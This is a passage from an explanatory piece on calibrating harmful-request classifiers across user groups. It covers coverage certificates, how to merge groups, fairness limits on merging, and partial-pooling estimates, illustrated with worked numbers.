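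Priye and colleagues found a similar loss of coverage with fewer groups. Their comment moderator could handle 97% of cases with a single 90% certificate, but 85% when each of five groups needed its own. Dividing traffic into groups can also raise coverage. In a film-recommendation system with an 80% target, using two groups raised coverage from 65% to 79% because each group could have a more suitable threshold. With all 18 groups separate, coverage dropped to 47%.

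They also designed a method for deciding which groups to merge. It uses one set of labels to propose groupings and another to choose between them, so that a grouping isn't chosen just because it fits noise in the first set. In simulations, this raised coverage by an average of six percentage points over merging groups into units with similar amounts of traffic. The advantage over random groupings was only two points, and the median improvement was zero. Most of the benefit came from choosing with fresh labels, which a company can do without a sophisticated algorithm.

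A certificate for a merged group can hide a high error rate in one of its members, just as a low average refusal rate can hide a high one for biologists. Priye and colleagues therefore advise against merging groups that fairness or the law requires a company to keep separate. But restricting merges can greatly reduce coverage, which fell by 17 to 25 points in one dataset when they allowed merging only between requests with related meanings.

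Partial pooling is often a good compromise. The company estimates a group's harmful share as

w · (the group's own share) + (1 − w) · (the pooled share), where w = n / (n + k)

and k is p(1 − p) divided by the variance of the true shares between groups. If groups typically differ from a pooled share of 80% by five points, k is 0.16/0.0025, or 64. A language with 64 labels, of which 70% are harmful, then gets an estimate of 75%. As its labels accumulate, the estimate moves towards its own data.

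A company can similarly recalibrate by fitting one slope for all languages and a separate intercept for each. Medical evidence gives this some support. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* compared ways of adapting a model to different regions. It found that models fitted only to the target region varied more in some settings, while shifting the intercept was simple and consistent. A method that gave extra weight to related patients from elsewhere did about as well in most regions, but was sensitive to the very small sample in one.

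Partial pooling works worst for a small group whose true share of harmful requests is far from the pooled share. If only 40% of the high-scoring requests in a language are harmful, the partially pooled estimate after the first 64 labels will typically be 60%, and the company will keep blocking too many requests from that language's speakers. A large gap between a group's own labels and the pooled share is therefore a reason to buy more labels for that group, even if it is too small to justify the expense under the cost formula.
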